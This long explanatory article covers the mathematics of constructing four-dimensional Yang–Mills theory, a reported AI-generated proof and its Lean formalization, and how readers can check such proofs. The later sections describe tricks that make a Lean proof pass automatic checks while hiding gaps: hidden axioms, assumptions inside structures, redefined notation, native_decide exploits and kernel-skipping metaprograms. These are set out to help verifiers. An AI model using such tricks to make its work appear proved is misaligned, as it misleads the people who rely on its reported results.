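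If the coupling g stays fixed as the lattice spacing a shrinks, all correlations between separate points can vanish, so g has to depend on a. Asymptotic freedom, the weakening of the force at shorter distances, determines how. Because g describes the interaction at distance a, it must go to zero along with a.

David Gross and Frank Wilczek, and independently David Politzer, calculated the rate in 1973. The leading approximation, known as the one-loop formula, is

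1/g²(a) = (11N/24π²) ln(1/(aΛ)),

where Λ sets the scale of the theory. For SU(3), the factor in front of the logarithm is 33/(24π²), or about 0.139. Halving a adds ln 2, or about 0.693, to the logarithm. This raises 1/g² by about 0.0966 and 6/g² by about 0.58, however small a already is.

The number 11 is the sum of two contributions, 12 and −1. Gluons continually appear and vanish in the vacuum. Like any charged particles, they partly shield a charge from its surroundings, which contributes the −1. Gluons also have spin and respond to the field like small magnets. This has the opposite effect and contributes the 12.

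Because 6/g² grows only logarithmically as the spacing shrinks, raising it from 6 to 12, which halves g², takes about ten halvings of the spacing. The spacing is then about 1,300 times smaller, and a grid covering the same region has about three trillion times as many points. Computers cannot shrink the spacing very far, but a proof has to handle the limit as it goes to zero.

The formula is also an approximation. In simulations near 6/g² = 6, halving the spacing corresponds to an increase in 6/g² of a little under 0.5, whereas the formula gives 0.58. Close to the limit the formula gives g² accurately, but never accurately enough to hold the physics fixed, because the next correction to 1/g² grows without bound, like ln ln(1/(aΛ)). With the one-loop formula alone, the distance at which the force becomes strong would shrink slowly to zero, in proportion to ln(1/(aΛ)) raised to the power −51/121.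 A construction must either include the next correction or fix the coupling at some physical distance and work backwards to the value of g needed on the finest grid.

### Why four dimensions are harder than three

In three dimensions, g² has units of one over length, so the strength of the interaction on a grid with spacing a is g²a. Halving the spacing halves this strength. If the error from each scale is proportional to the strength at that scale, the errors add up like 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds 2.

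In four dimensions g² has no units, and the interaction weakens only logarithmically as the lattice spacing shrinks. For SU(3), the one-loop formula gives g² ≈ 10.4/k after k halvings from a spacing of 1/Λ. Errors proportional to g² at each scale would add up like 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which grows without bound, whereas errors proportional to g⁴ add up like 1 + ¼ + 1/9 + …, which converges. A proof must therefore calculate the larger effects at every scale, absorb them into the coupling, and show that the remaining errors are small enough for their sum to converge.

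The four-dimensional scalar field that becomes Gaussian in the continuum limit behaves in the opposite way, with an interaction that grows stronger at short distances. Asymptotic freedom helps with a construction because it makes the coupling weak at those distances. In the mid-1980s, Krzysztof Gawędzki and Antti Kupiainen, and separately Joel Feldman, Jacques Magnen, Vincent Rivasseau and Roland Sénéor, used it to construct the Gross–Neveu model, a theory of interacting fermions in two dimensions. The coupling in that model also shrinks logarithmically, but the model has no gauge symmetry, and expansions for fermions converge far better than those for gauge fields.

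Yoh Tanimoto, who was reading Balaban's papers at the time, commented under Woit's post on formalization that taking the continuum limit is extremely hard, even without the mass gap.

### Renormalization one scale at a time

Block renormalization replaces the single difficult limit with a long chain of similar steps. The chain starts from a grid of spacing 2^(−K). Each step removes the finest details and doubles the spacing, so after K steps the spacing is 1. The aim is to bound the theory on this coarse grid uniformly as K goes to infinity.

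A step begins by sorting the grid points into blocks, for example with two points along each side and 16 in total. Each pair of neighbouring blocks gets a new link element V, which averages the turns along many short paths from one block to the other. The average of several matrices in the group usually lies outside the group, so V is the group element nearest to it. The action S′ on the coarser grid comes from integrating over every fine configuration U that has the average V:

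e^(−S′(V)) = ∫ e^(−S(U)) dU.

This equation is exact. The partition function stays the same, and so does the average of any quantity that depends only on V.

In two dimensions, the calculation can be done by hand if the plaquette weight is chosen suitably. The weight of U_p is the probability density for a random walk on the group to go from the identity to U_p in time t = g²a². Each link belongs to two plaquettes, and integrating over a shared link merges them into a rectangle. The rectangle has the same kind of weight with 2t in place of t, because a walk for time t followed by another for time t is a walk for time 2t. Merging four plaquettes gives 4t = g²(2a)², so the coarse grid has exactly the same form as the fine one, with the same g.

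In four dimensions each link belongs to six plaquettes. Integrating over the link couples all six, and S′ gains new terms for larger loops of every shape. Nobody can write down all of these terms, so the proof has to bound them.

#### Small and large fields

When g is small, most plaquettes are close to the identity. Where they are, the proof can start from the smoothest fine configuration with the given average V and treat differences from it as small fluctuations. The integral over these fluctuations is nearly Gaussian, and the corrections form a series in powers of g. The series usually diverges, so the proof calculates a few terms and bounds the remainder.

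This fails wherever U_p is far from the identity. Such plaquettes are rare, but a large enough grid will contain some. One could, for example, count a plaquette as having a large field when N − Re Tr U_p exceeds g²(ln(1/g²))². Its factor in e^(−S) is then at most

exp(−2(ln(1/g²))²).

For g² = 0.01 this is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, and as g goes to zero it shrinks faster than any power of g. The proof can therefore use a crude bound in these regions and needs the careful calculation only elsewhere.

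A region with a large field on a fine grid still affects its surroundings several steps later, and a field that looks small on a fine grid may look large on a coarser one. The bounds have to cover every arrangement of such regions at every scale.

#### Controlling the action

S′ has infinitely many terms, but we can tell from their units which ones could cause problems. If a term has units of 1/length^D, its coefficient is multiplied by 2^(4−D) when the spacing doubles. For a constant, D = 0 and the factor is 16, but a constant cancels from every average. For Tr F², D = 4 and the factor is 1, so only the logarithmic change remains. The next terms allowed by gauge symmetry and the symmetries of the grid have D = 6, so their coefficients shrink by a factor of four with each doubling.

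A term such as Tr A², which would give the gauge field a mass, has D = 2 and would grow fourfold at each step. It changes when the clocks are reset, so a method that preserves gauge symmetry never produces it. This is one of the main advantages of Wilson's lattice. The only number left to adjust is the coupling, which for SU(3) changes as

1/g′² = 1/g² − 0.0966 + terms of order g².

The proof then works by induction. Suppose the action consists of a Yang–Mills term with a small coupling, further terms that decay exponentially with the size of the region they involve, and the contributions from large fields. The proof must show that after another step the action has the same form and obeys the same bounds. If each step worsened the bounds by a fixed factor, however close to 1, they would be useless after infinitely many steps.

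The coupling g grows as the grid becomes coarser and is no longer small at the distance 1/Λ, so the induction has to stop somewhat short of that distance. Beyond the stopping point, neither an expansion in powers of g nor a strong-coupling argument such as Dobrushin's applies.

#### Extracting a limit

Once the bounds hold for every K, the compactness argument that gives a limit for Wilson loops also works for quantities that are not automatically bounded, such as correlations between averages of Tr F² over small boxes. The renormalization bounds also make it possible to prove a useful property of the limit.

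Reflection positivity is the easiest property to carry over, because a limit of non-negative numbers is non-negative. Rotation invariance is harder, because the limit must be unchanged by rotations through any angle, while a four-dimensional grid has only 384 rotations and reflections that map it to itself. The terms that distinguish the grid's directions from others have D = 6 or more, so their effect should vanish roughly as a². But compactness does not guarantee a unique limit, so the proof must directly rule out the possibility that a tilted grid has a different limit from an upright one.

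Making the region infinite requires bounds that do not depend on its size. Reflection positivity can help here too. Divide the region into n blocks, let A be a quantity that depends on the field in only one of them, and let A_all be the product of n mirrored copies of A, one in each block. Repeated reflections give

|⟨A⟩| ≤ ⟨A_all⟩^(1/n).

If the average on the right is at most Cⁿ for some constant C, then ⟨A⟩ is at most C in size, however many blocks there are. This inequality, called a chessboard estimate, turns a bound for the whole region into a bound for one part of it. It needs no expansion at long distances, where the coupling is strong.

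### What mathematicians had proved before 2026

Osterwalder and Seiler proved in 1978 that Wilson's lattice theory satisfies reflection positivity and that its correlations decay exponentially at strong coupling. By the end of the 1980s, mathematicians had constructed Yang–Mills theory in continuous two-dimensional spacetime, where they could solve it exactly.

Balaban went furthest with the block method in four dimensions. Between 1984 and 1989 he published a long series of papers that developed the averaging of gauge fields, the expansion around smooth configurations and, last of all, the treatment of large fields. He handled three dimensions first, in 1985. His main four-dimensional result is called ultraviolet stability. After dividing out a known constant, the partition function in a finite region of volume V satisfies

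e^(−cV) ≤ Z ≤ e^(cV),

where c does not depend on the lattice spacing.

The result shows that the infinities cancel, but it concerns only Z, which is a single number for each grid. To control the correlation functions, one has to insert the observables into the integral and repeat the induction, tracking how they change at every step. Balaban did not publish that part, nor a limit in which the region becomes infinite. His papers are also notoriously hard to read. In the 2010s, Jonathan Dimock wrote a series of articles explaining the method by applying it to the much simpler case of a scalar field in three dimensions.

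In 1993, Magnen, Rivasseau and Sénéor worked in continuous spacetime and limited the wavelengths of the field instead of using a grid. Their paper lays the basis for constructing the Schwinger functions of SU(2) Yang–Mills theory with arbitrarily short wavelengths included. Limiting the wavelengths breaks gauge symmetry, so they added terms to the action to restore it and showed that these terms do not make the integral diverge when the field is large. They used one gauge for large fields and another for small ones. They also checked that the result satisfies the equations expressing gauge symmetry.

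Their construction keeps an infrared cutoff, which excludes waves longer than a certain length. It also leaves out fields that cannot be deformed smoothly to zero. Their method cannot include distances at which the coupling is strong, so it cannot remove the cutoff.

Balaban's work and theirs therefore stop at a similar point. Both deal with short distances, where asymptotic freedom helps, and neither covers infinite spacetime. In 2000, Jaffe and Witten thought mathematicians could probably extend existing methods to a full construction in a finite region with its opposite sides joined, but they knew of no method that might lead to one in an infinite region.

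### What OpenAI's proof adds

DoNews reports that OpenAI's model extended Balaban's argument to an infinite region, a step for which Jaffe and Witten could see no method. According to Antipov's summary, the Gross committee judged that the construction carries out the steps needed to pass from the lattice to continuous spacetime for pure Yang–Mills theory. The work does not prove that the infinite-volume limit is unique. A compactness argument would also leave uniqueness unproved, but Antipov does not describe how the proof takes the limit.

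On 6 November 4gravitons noted that OpenAI had said little about how it reached the result. The committee published its positive assessment on 10 November, and the Lean and informal proofs have both been online since 25 November. Antipov reports that the proof is so long and complicated that even experienced physicists had been unable to follow all of its reasoning. The reviewers used Astra, one of OpenAI's models, to study the code, and they acknowledged that their understanding was still incomplete. Researchers had not yet reconstructed the proof's logic or worked out which of its ideas were new.

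The documented steps are that the proof starts from a lattice, refines it to a continuum and reaches infinite volume. Antipov and DoNews do not explain how it controls large fields, how it gets from the partition function to correlation functions, or how it keeps its bounds independent of the size of the region. Balaban's papers offer a method for controlling large fields but not for the other two problems, so those two are the most likely places for new mathematics. Antipov and DoNews also do not make clear whether the proof follows Balaban's method closely or only shares its starting point.

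In the committee's statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues wrote of OpenAI's material that "the earlier work on which the construction rests is not properly credited". They did not name that work. Balaban's is the obvious candidate, but DoNews reports that OpenAI had openly linked the result to his programme. The complaint could be about how the manuscript cites him for particular steps, or about other people's work.

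Missing credit is easy to overlook in a formal proof. In an ordinary paper, an author who needs one of Balaban's bounds can cite it, which shows where it came from. In Lean, the author has to prove the bound again or assume it explicitly, and the kernel accepts a new proof whether or not the code mentions Balaban. To learn that the proof draws on his work, readers have to check the informal proof or recognize the method themselves.

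Douglas and colleagues are reviewing OpenAI's proof for fair attribution as well as correctness, and they plan to do the same for the other work on four-dimensional Yang–Mills theory that people have sent them. Proper citations would also make OpenAI's argument easier to understand, because specialists could tell which steps they already know and which they need to study.

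## How the Lean proof was built

OpenAI's model first wrote the proof in ordinary prose, finishing on 9 September 2026 according to DoNews, and the formalization was complete 37 days later. The written proof is 1,147 pages long (Lausson, 2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*). The public saw the formalization before the written proof. On 9 November, the Gross committee announced that it was putting the proof on GitHub, with a part still missing (Lausson, 2026, *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*). The rest followed on 25 November.

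OpenAI seems to have deliberately held the result back during the Lean work. The day after the announcement, theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mathstodon, quoted a statement by the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent body at the Institute for Advanced Study. The group wrote that OpenAI had said it delayed release until the formalization was complete, and that no scientific reason for waiting remained. The quoted lines do not name the result, but they almost certainly concern Yang–Mills, because physics was the only one of the three fields in which nothing was public yet.

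OpenAI had not waited like this with its previous release. On 6 October it published 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. In a passage reposted by theHigherGeometer (2026), Xena looked at 290 results that came with code and found that the code for around 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Xena's impression is that the company published while some formalizations were unfinished.

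### The model, the agents and the size of the code

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the best account of how the company's system works on problems of this kind. OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September, after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, it set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. OpenAI gave different groups different versions of each problem, and used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

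Yang–Mills was on that list. But after about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, OpenAI moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. They solved Navier–Stokes on 5 September, four days before the date DoNews gives for the Yang–Mills proof. The dates are consistent with agents then returning to Yang–Mills, but the Navier–Stokes post reports no progress on that problem and does not link the later proof to the same run.

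OpenAI's rough timeline, which 4gravitons mentions, does not show how many agents took part in the Yang–Mills work, how much computing they used or which model wrote the Lean code. OpenAI had disclosed more in October, when *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* came with ten summaries of the model's reasoning and estimates of computing, which averaged about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result.

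The committee's statements of 3 and 25 November do not describe the size of the Yang–Mills code or how it is divided into files. Douglas and colleagues estimate, as a rule of thumb, that a formal proof is about five times as long as an informal one. At 40 lines a page, the 1,147-page informal proof would become about 230,000 lines of Lean. For comparison, Mathlib, which has several hundred active contributors, grows by about 300,000 lines a year. The true figure for the Yang–Mills code could be far from this estimate, because the ratio describes code that people have edited to be short and readable.

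The versions of Lean and Mathlib matter to anyone who wants to run the proof. Mathlib's contributors keep renaming theorems and changing definitions, so code that compiles with one version often fails with the next. A Lean project normally records its Lean version in a file called `lean-toolchain` and the exact version of each library in `lake-manifest.json`.

### How people and agents build a large Lean proof

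The work starts with the statement. Once its definitions are in place, the author splits the proof into lemmas, which are smaller theorems that together imply the main one, and writes each lemma's statement in Lean with `sorry` where the proof should go. Here is a small case that continues the lattice sketch from the previous section. It shows that resetting the clocks changes the total turn around a plaquette from U_p to gU_pg⁻¹, which leaves the trace alone:

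```lean
def resetClocks {L : ℕ} {G : Type} [Group G] (g : Site L → G)
    (U : Site L → Fin 4 → G) (x : Site L) (i : Fin 4) : G :=
  g x * U x i * (g (step x i))⁻¹

theorem step_comm {L : ℕ} (x : Site L) (i j : Fin 4) :
    step (step x i) j = step (step x j) i := by
  sorry

theorem plaquette_reset {L : ℕ} {G : Type} [Group G]
    (g : Site L → G) (U : Site L → Fin 4 → G)
    (x : Site L) (i j : Fin 4) :
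    plaquette (resetClocks g U) x i j
      = g x * plaquette U x i j * (g x)⁻¹ := by
  simp only [plaquette, resetClocks]
  rw [step_comm x i j]
  group
```

`resetClocks` multiplies each link element by the new setting at one end and the inverse of the new setting at the other. When the four links around a square are multiplied together, the settings at the corners cancel in pairs, except at the starting point. At the corner opposite the start, they cancel only if a step in direction i and then j leads to the same place as a step in j and then i, which is what `step_comm` states. `plaquette_reset` uses `step_comm`, and the `group` tactic does the remaining algebra.

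Lean accepts the file with a warning about the `sorry`. The gap is easy to fill, since the two sides are identical if i and j are the same direction, and the steps change different coordinates if they differ. But leaving it open lets one person prove `step_comm` while another proves `plaquette_reset`, because they need to agree only on the lemma's statement. A speaker in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) compares the mathematician in such a project to a program manager, who sets the architecture while people all over the world fill the holes. Dividing the work this way also suits thousands of AI agents.

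Keeping track of thousands of lemmas is a substantial task. A reader commenting on Cook's blog post *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* attributes the success of an Anthropic effort to Prove2Me, a tool that maintains a graph of proved and open subgoals. Before the switch to Prove2Me, according to the reader, the agents could not keep track of what they had proved.

Some definitions turn out to be wrong along the way. If `plaquette` were missing the first of its two inverses, the settings at the corners would no longer cancel, and `plaquette_reset` would be false. Whoever tried to prove it would get stuck, find the mistake, correct the definition, and repair every proof that relied on the old one. A mistake that makes theorems easier to prove doesn't get anyone stuck, so it can go unnoticed. Anyone who tried to construct a theory satisfying the vacuum axiom in *Millennium Prize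 Problems in Lean 4* would have discovered that the axiom was contradictory.

#### How the lattice project is divided

Douglas's project on lattice Yang–Mills theory at strong coupling, *lgt*, is a full-size example. Its documentation lists 19 Lean files in six folders. They begin with the geometry of the grid, then add gauge fields, the Wilson action, the probability measure and the machinery for Dobrushin's method, and end with the file that assembles the theorem. Two of Douglas's other libraries supply general results, including the theory of Dobrushin's method, so other projects can use them without the gauge-theory code. The project uses version 4.29.0 of both Lean and Mathlib, and a first build takes 15 to 30 minutes.

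An earlier, general version of the central theorem has about 28 hypotheses, including that various functions are continuous or integrable and that changing one link has a limited influence on its neighbours. A second theorem derives those from about ten others. The final theorems assume only that the grid has at least two dimensions and three points in each direction, that the matrices are at least 1 × 1, and that the coupling is strong enough.

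The last gap was geometric. Dobrushin's method bounds the correlation between two links, but the theorem concerns two plaquettes. Each plaquette has four links, so the proof adds up 16 pairs and shows that the total is at most

16 α^((r−1)/2) / (1−α),

where r is the distance between the plaquettes in grid steps and α < 1 measures the influence of one link on its neighbours. The exponent is a whole number in Lean, which rounds the division down, so plaquettes four steps apart get a factor of α rather than α^1.5. Douglas and Rajasekaran closed this gap on 4 May 2026.

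Hypotheses in a formalization need checking because they can hide unfinished work that the usual search for missing proofs does not reveal. A theorem that starts "assume the following estimate holds" can have a complete proof, with no `sorry` and no extra axiom, even though nobody has proved the estimate. *lgt* includes an unfinished module that relies on such hypotheses, meant to carry results from a coarse grid to a fine one. The documentation lists several of the module's inputs as hypotheses.

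### The mathematics that Lean needed first

The textbook theorems behind a research proof must be in a library before anyone can formalize the proof. Douglas and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that Mathlib covered the undergraduate curriculum fairly well, but that at its rate of growth the prerequisites for research on differential equations, geometry and Lie groups were many years away. A construction that goes from a lattice to the continuum draws on several areas of mathematics, which Mathlib covered very unevenly.

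Haar measure was the easiest part, because Mathlib already has it. *lgt* uses one copy of the measure for each link to define the lattice theory. Working with matrices also avoids much of the general theory of Lie groups. Replacing U(n) with another group of unitary matrices requires supplying a few facts about its trace.

Distributions are harder. A quantum field in four dimensions fluctuates so strongly at short distances that it has no value at a single point. Mathematicians therefore average it against a test function, a smooth function that decays quickly at large distances. A distribution is a rule that assigns a number to each test function, so a random field becomes a random distribution.

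For the free field, Douglas and colleagues needed a probability measure on the space of all distributions. The standard tool is Minlos' theorem, which produces such a measure from a formula for the averages if the space of test functions has a technical property called nuclearity. Lean had neither the theorem nor a proof of nuclearity for this space. The first release of the code assumed both, along with Goursat's theorem, a basic result about complex functions. The group and volunteers from the Lean community later proved these assumptions or changed the proof so that it didn't need them.

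Much less existed for cluster expansions, which mathematical physicists use to show that distant parts of a system hardly affect each other. The method starts with a product of factors, one for each small region, and writes each as 1 plus a small correction. Multiplying out gives a sum of terms, and in each term the regions whose corrections appear join up into connected clusters. Suppose a cluster of n blocks has weight at most εⁿ, and at most Cⁿ such clusters contain a given block. The total weight of all clusters through that block is then at most

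Cε + (Cε)² + (Cε)³ + … = Cε/(1 − Cε),

as long as Cε is less than 1. If Cε is 0.1, the total is about 0.11, whatever the size of the whole region. That independence from size is what a proof needs when it lets the region grow.

A paper can bound the number of clusters in one line with a reference, but in Lean someone has to define a cluster, prove the bound, and justify every rearrangement of the sum. *lgt* avoids clusters by using Dobrushin's method, which works at strong coupling. A construction of the continuum theory also has to control weak coupling, with bounds that hold after any number of changes of scale. Proving those bounds by induction is probably most of the work in a Yang–Mills formalization, and neither of Douglas's projects contains that induction.

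A renormalization argument is full of long algebraic calculations, which add to the work of formalizing it. Douglas and colleagues found the algebra in physics papers among the hardest things to put into Lean. They thought this ironic, since algebra is rigorous when used properly.

### From nine months to 17 hours

In 2005 the computer scientists Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook took a working week. Tools improved slowly after that, and then very fast. Douglas and his three co-authors worked on the free field from July 2025 to March 2026 using Claude Code, GPT Codex and Gemini, all publicly available. A few months before they started, AI assistants could not write Lean well enough for the project. By the end, the assistants had improved noticeably, and some of the team's advice on methods was already out of date.

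The people still made the main decisions, such as which definition of a quantum field theory to use, and sometimes chose constructions that physicists would find unusual. They thought that perhaps by 2027 a mathematician would only have to supply the informal statement and the AI would do the rest.

For Navier–Stokes this happened in September 2026. About 10,000 agents working at the same time found the proof in 88 hours, using 2.7 million messages and 130 billion tokens of output. GPT-6 Astra then formalized and verified the 166-page paper in 17 hours. Astra was weaker than the model that had found the proof, and OpenAI had released Astra the week before, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. OpenAI evidently no longer needed its best model to translate a finished proof into Lean.

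Cook tried to estimate the labour saved by assuming that a textbook page takes 40 hours to formalize and a research page takes 20 times as long, or 800 hours. At that rate, 166 pages of research would take 132,800 hours of human labour, nearly 8,000 times the 17 hours OpenAI reported. The factor of 20 is a guess, and the comparison is between human working hours and elapsed time. If 1,000 copies of Astra had worked in parallel, their combined running time would have been 17,000 hours, and the ratio would drop to about eight. Comparing costs would be more informative, but OpenAI's post doesn't include the cost of the Lean work.

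| Formalization | Written source | Who wrote the Lean code | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free field in four dimensions | Textbook by Glimm and Jaffe | Four researchers with AI assistants | Nine months |
| Navier–Stokes | 166 pages | GPT-6 Astra | 17 hours |
| Pure Yang–Mills | 1,147 pages | Unknown | Complete 37 days after the written proof |

At the pace of the Navier–Stokes work, 1,147 pages would take about 117 hours, or five days. The Yang–Mills formalization took 37 days to be ready, more than seven times as long. Part of the gap may be idle time, since DoNews does not say when the Lean work began, and OpenAI's model was also working on quantum chromodynamics until 18 September. A better explanation is that the Navier–Stokes problem uses analysis that Mathlib covers comparatively well, whereas a Yang–Mills proof needs a large body of constructive field theory that nobody had formalized.

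### Whether the code follows the written proof

The 37 days between the two versions suggest that the agents worked from the written proof, but they did not have to follow it line by line, because a theorem can be proved in more than one way. For example, Osterwalder and Seiler used a cluster expansion in 1978 to prove that correlations decay in the strongly coupled lattice theory, while *lgt* proves decay with Dobrushin's method. Lean's approval of that code therefore does not show whether each step of the 1978 paper is right.

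Agents have good reasons to depart from the written proof. If it cites a theorem that Mathlib lacks, finding another argument may be quicker than formalizing the theorem, as the free-field project found with some of its assumptions. An agent may also discover that a lemma is false as written and prove a weaker one that suffices, leaving an error in the paper that is absent from the code.

Douglas and colleagues said in early November that comparing the two versions was part of the task, but they did not report in their statement of 25 November how closely the versions agree. This will matter to anyone who wants to learn the argument, because they will read the 1,147 pages, and the Lean check supports those pages only where the code follows the same argument.

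### Sussman and Alpöge's attempt

Ethan Sussman and Levent Alpöge, who were also using AI on the problem, posted their unfinished work in a GitHub repository under Sussman's name, with a title describing it as an experiment with language models. According to OpenAI's timeline, they posted it after the company had its result. The posting date doesn't show how close they were to a proof, since they may have worked on the problem for a long time before posting anything.

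OpenAI later realized that the rumour that had led it to try all the open Millennium problems on 1 September was about Alpöge's work with Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. The two had in fact solved a problem about fluids without viscosity, under an applied force. OpenAI says it saw none of their work before they released it, though it could not rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. That statement covers the fluid problems and does not mention Yang–Mills.

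## Checking that Lean accepts the proof

The Lean proof has been publicly available in the Gross committee's GitHub repository since 10 November 2026. A reader can confirm that it is valid without following the argument. This involves building the code, checking what the final theorem assumes, and running the compiled proof through an independent checker. Any one of these checks can pass on a worthless proof, so careful readers run all three.

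### Building the code

For a typical Lean project, the first commands look like this, where `COMMIT` stands for the identifier of the exact version to be checked:

```bash
git checkout COMMIT
cat lean-toolchain
lake exe cache get
lake build
grep -rnw sorry --include="*.lean" --exclude-dir=.lake .
```

The second line shows which Lean release the project uses, and the third downloads a compiled copy of Mathlib. `lake build` then compiles the project with the library versions recorded in `lake-manifest.json`. The last line searches the project's own files for `sorry`.

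Authors can change a repository after someone has checked it, so uda-lab ties each certificate of a successful build to a single commit. Whether a proof compiles can also depend on the release of Lean. *The Footprint Moved* describes how Artificial Wasteland tested 26 Lean files behind claims on its own website and found that two no longer compiled with the newest release.

Lean code can run arbitrary programs while it compiles, including ones that delete files. So when Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, who runs the Xena Project, to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of his computer. The proof had 13 million lines, and his machine quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and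 the build succeeded.

Some announced proofs fail at this step. Washburn's 2025 code for Yang–Mills theory did, and a search for `sorry` would not have revealed the problem.

A build can also succeed without checking the main theorem, because `lake build` normally compiles only a project's main file and the files it imports, directly or indirectly. If nothing imports the file containing the theorem, Lean never checks it. uda-lab keeps its unfinished work in a separate module that isn't imported, and documents this. A reader can rule out the problem by writing a new file that imports the file containing the final theorem and displays the theorem with `#check`.

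### Searching for `sorry`

The text search can raise false alarms. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* examines an OpenAI release from August 2026. The release's ten main files contain no `sorry`, but the word appears in a folder called `ComparatorChallenges`. The files there state each theorem and deliberately leave the proof blank, so that a program called comparator can test whether the real proof matches the statement. OpenAI's October release of 722 papers has a folder with the same name.

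The search can also miss a real gap. Lean translates `sorry` into `sorryAx`, an axiom that proves any statement. An author can write that name directly or define a new command that produces it. The gap may also be in an imported library, which the search does not cover.

Checking the compiled proof is more reliable than reading the source code. *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean*, from a university course, explains that `sorry` remains in the compiled proof as an ordinary term. The command `#print axioms` can therefore find it, however many lemmas separate it from the final theorem.

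### The three standard axioms

Most theorems in Mathlib depend on some or all of three axioms.

`propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other, so that Lean can replace one with the other inside a larger statement.

Given a type and a relation on its elements, Lean can form a new type in which the axiom `Quot.sound` makes related elements equal. Getting from Euclidean space to a quantum theory requires this, because two expressions there count as the same vector if their difference has length zero.

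`Classical.choice` supplies an element of any type that has at least one, without a method for finding it. Together with the other two axioms, it implies that every proposition is either true or false.

Mathematicians use all three principles routinely. In 2019, Mario Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is consistent if ordinary set theory, together with some assumptions about very large infinite sets, is consistent.

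This file shows one good result and two bad ones, with Lean's output in the comments:

```lean
theorem true_or_false (p : Prop) : p ∨ ¬p := Classical.em p

theorem unfinished : 2 + 2 = 5 := sorry

axiom hard_part : 2 + 2 = 5
theorem assumed : 2 + 2 = 5 := hard_part

#print axioms true_or_false
-- 'true_or_false' depends on axioms: [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
#print axioms unfinished
-- 'unfinished' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
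#print axioms assumed
-- 'assumed' depends on axioms: [hard_part]
```

The file compiles, although Lean warns about the `sorry`. It doesn't warn about `hard_part`, because declaring an axiom is normal.

If a proof uses an extra axiom, it establishes the theorem only if that axiom is true. A false axiom, like the one here, can be used to prove anything. A true axiom can still replace the hard part of a proof. For example, an author could declare as an axiom that the bounds in a Yang–Mills construction still hold after every change of scale, and then prove everything else. The project would contain no `sorry` and could have 100,000 lines of valid code, and only one extra name in the list of axioms would show that the main difficulty remained.

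In *lgt*, the three main theorems about the mass gap on a lattice depend only on the standard axioms. The documentation includes the command's output, but this only records an earlier run, so it is safer for readers to run the command themselves.

The list of axioms can differ between Lean releases even if the file doesn't change. When Artificial Wasteland moved to the newest Lean, eight theorems gained `Classical.choice`. In a one-line example, the proof relies on the fact that Lean's two tests for whether numbers are equal give the same result. Lean 4.35.0 finds a proof of this fact without the axiom, while 4.36.0 finds one that uses it. The change is harmless, but it could alarm a reader who compares the output with older documentation.

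#### Compiled calculations

Some proofs depend on long calculations. The `decide` tactic makes the kernel carry out the calculation, which is safe but can be very slow. `native_decide` instead compiles the calculation into machine code, runs it and accepts the result. The proof's correctness then depends on Lean's compiler, which is much larger than the kernel, and on any hand-written replacements for compiled functions.

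In October 2023, Lean users discussed an example that exploited this by fetching random bytes. If the same expression is true on one run and false on the next, `native_decide` can prove two contradictory statements. A change to Lean now blocks that example. Any use of `native_decide` also appears in the output of `#print axioms`, in many releases as `Lean.ofReduceBool`. noze found no use of `native_decide` in the ten main files of OpenAI's August release, though it would be a tempting way to check the many numerical constants in a Yang–Mills proof.

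### Assumptions that do not appear as axioms

`#print axioms` does not list a theorem's own hypotheses. An author can also put an assumption inside a structure, where it is easy to overlook:

```lean
structure Estimate : Prop where
  bound : 2 + 2 = 5

theorem from_estimate (e : Estimate) : 2 + 2 = 5 := e.bound

#print axioms from_estimate
-- 'from_estimate' does not depend on any axioms
```

The theorem is valid, because 2 + 2 = 5 follows from an `Estimate`. But no `Estimate` exists, so the theorem is useless. In a large project, the structure might have 20 fields with reasonable names, one of which contains the bound that nobody knows how to prove.

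A reader can find such assumptions by using `#check` to display the full statement, including hypotheses the author declared hundreds of lines earlier, and then looking up every structure among them. This is manageable because an existence theorem should need very few hypotheses. A theorem about pure Yang–Mills theory has to mention the gauge group and its properties. Any other hypothesis needs an explanation, and any structure needs a proof that an example of it exists.

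Notation can also hide the meaning of a statement, because Lean lets authors redefine almost any symbol:

```lean
local infix:50 (priority := high) " = " => LE.le

theorem looks_wrong : 2 + 2 = 5 := by decide
```

The first line makes the equals sign mean "is at most", so the theorem states that 2 + 2 is at most 5, and Lean accepts the proof. Any other kernel will accept it too, because kernels work with the underlying functions and never handle notation. A reader can see the real statement by turning notation off with `set_option pp.notation false`.

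The automatic checks can miss a misleading proof. *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, by Sonny, tests them on seven tiny files that all build successfully. One contains no trick, five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one presents 1 as prime. `#print axioms` exposes two of the six tricks, which use an extra axiom or a placeholder. Another skips the kernel. The other three rely on misleading definitions or types and pass every automatic check, including one by a separate kernel, so only someone who reads the definitions will notice them.

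### Checking the proof outside Lean

Users can extend Lean with their own programs, called metaprograms. These run in the same process as the kernel, so a metaprogram can store a theorem in the compiled file without having the kernel check it. The build still succeeds, and `#print axioms` shows nothing unusual.

`leanchecker` catches this trick by sending every theorem through the kernel again. It does this in a new process that reads the compiled files without running the project's metaprograms. Sonny's kernel-skipping file fails this check.

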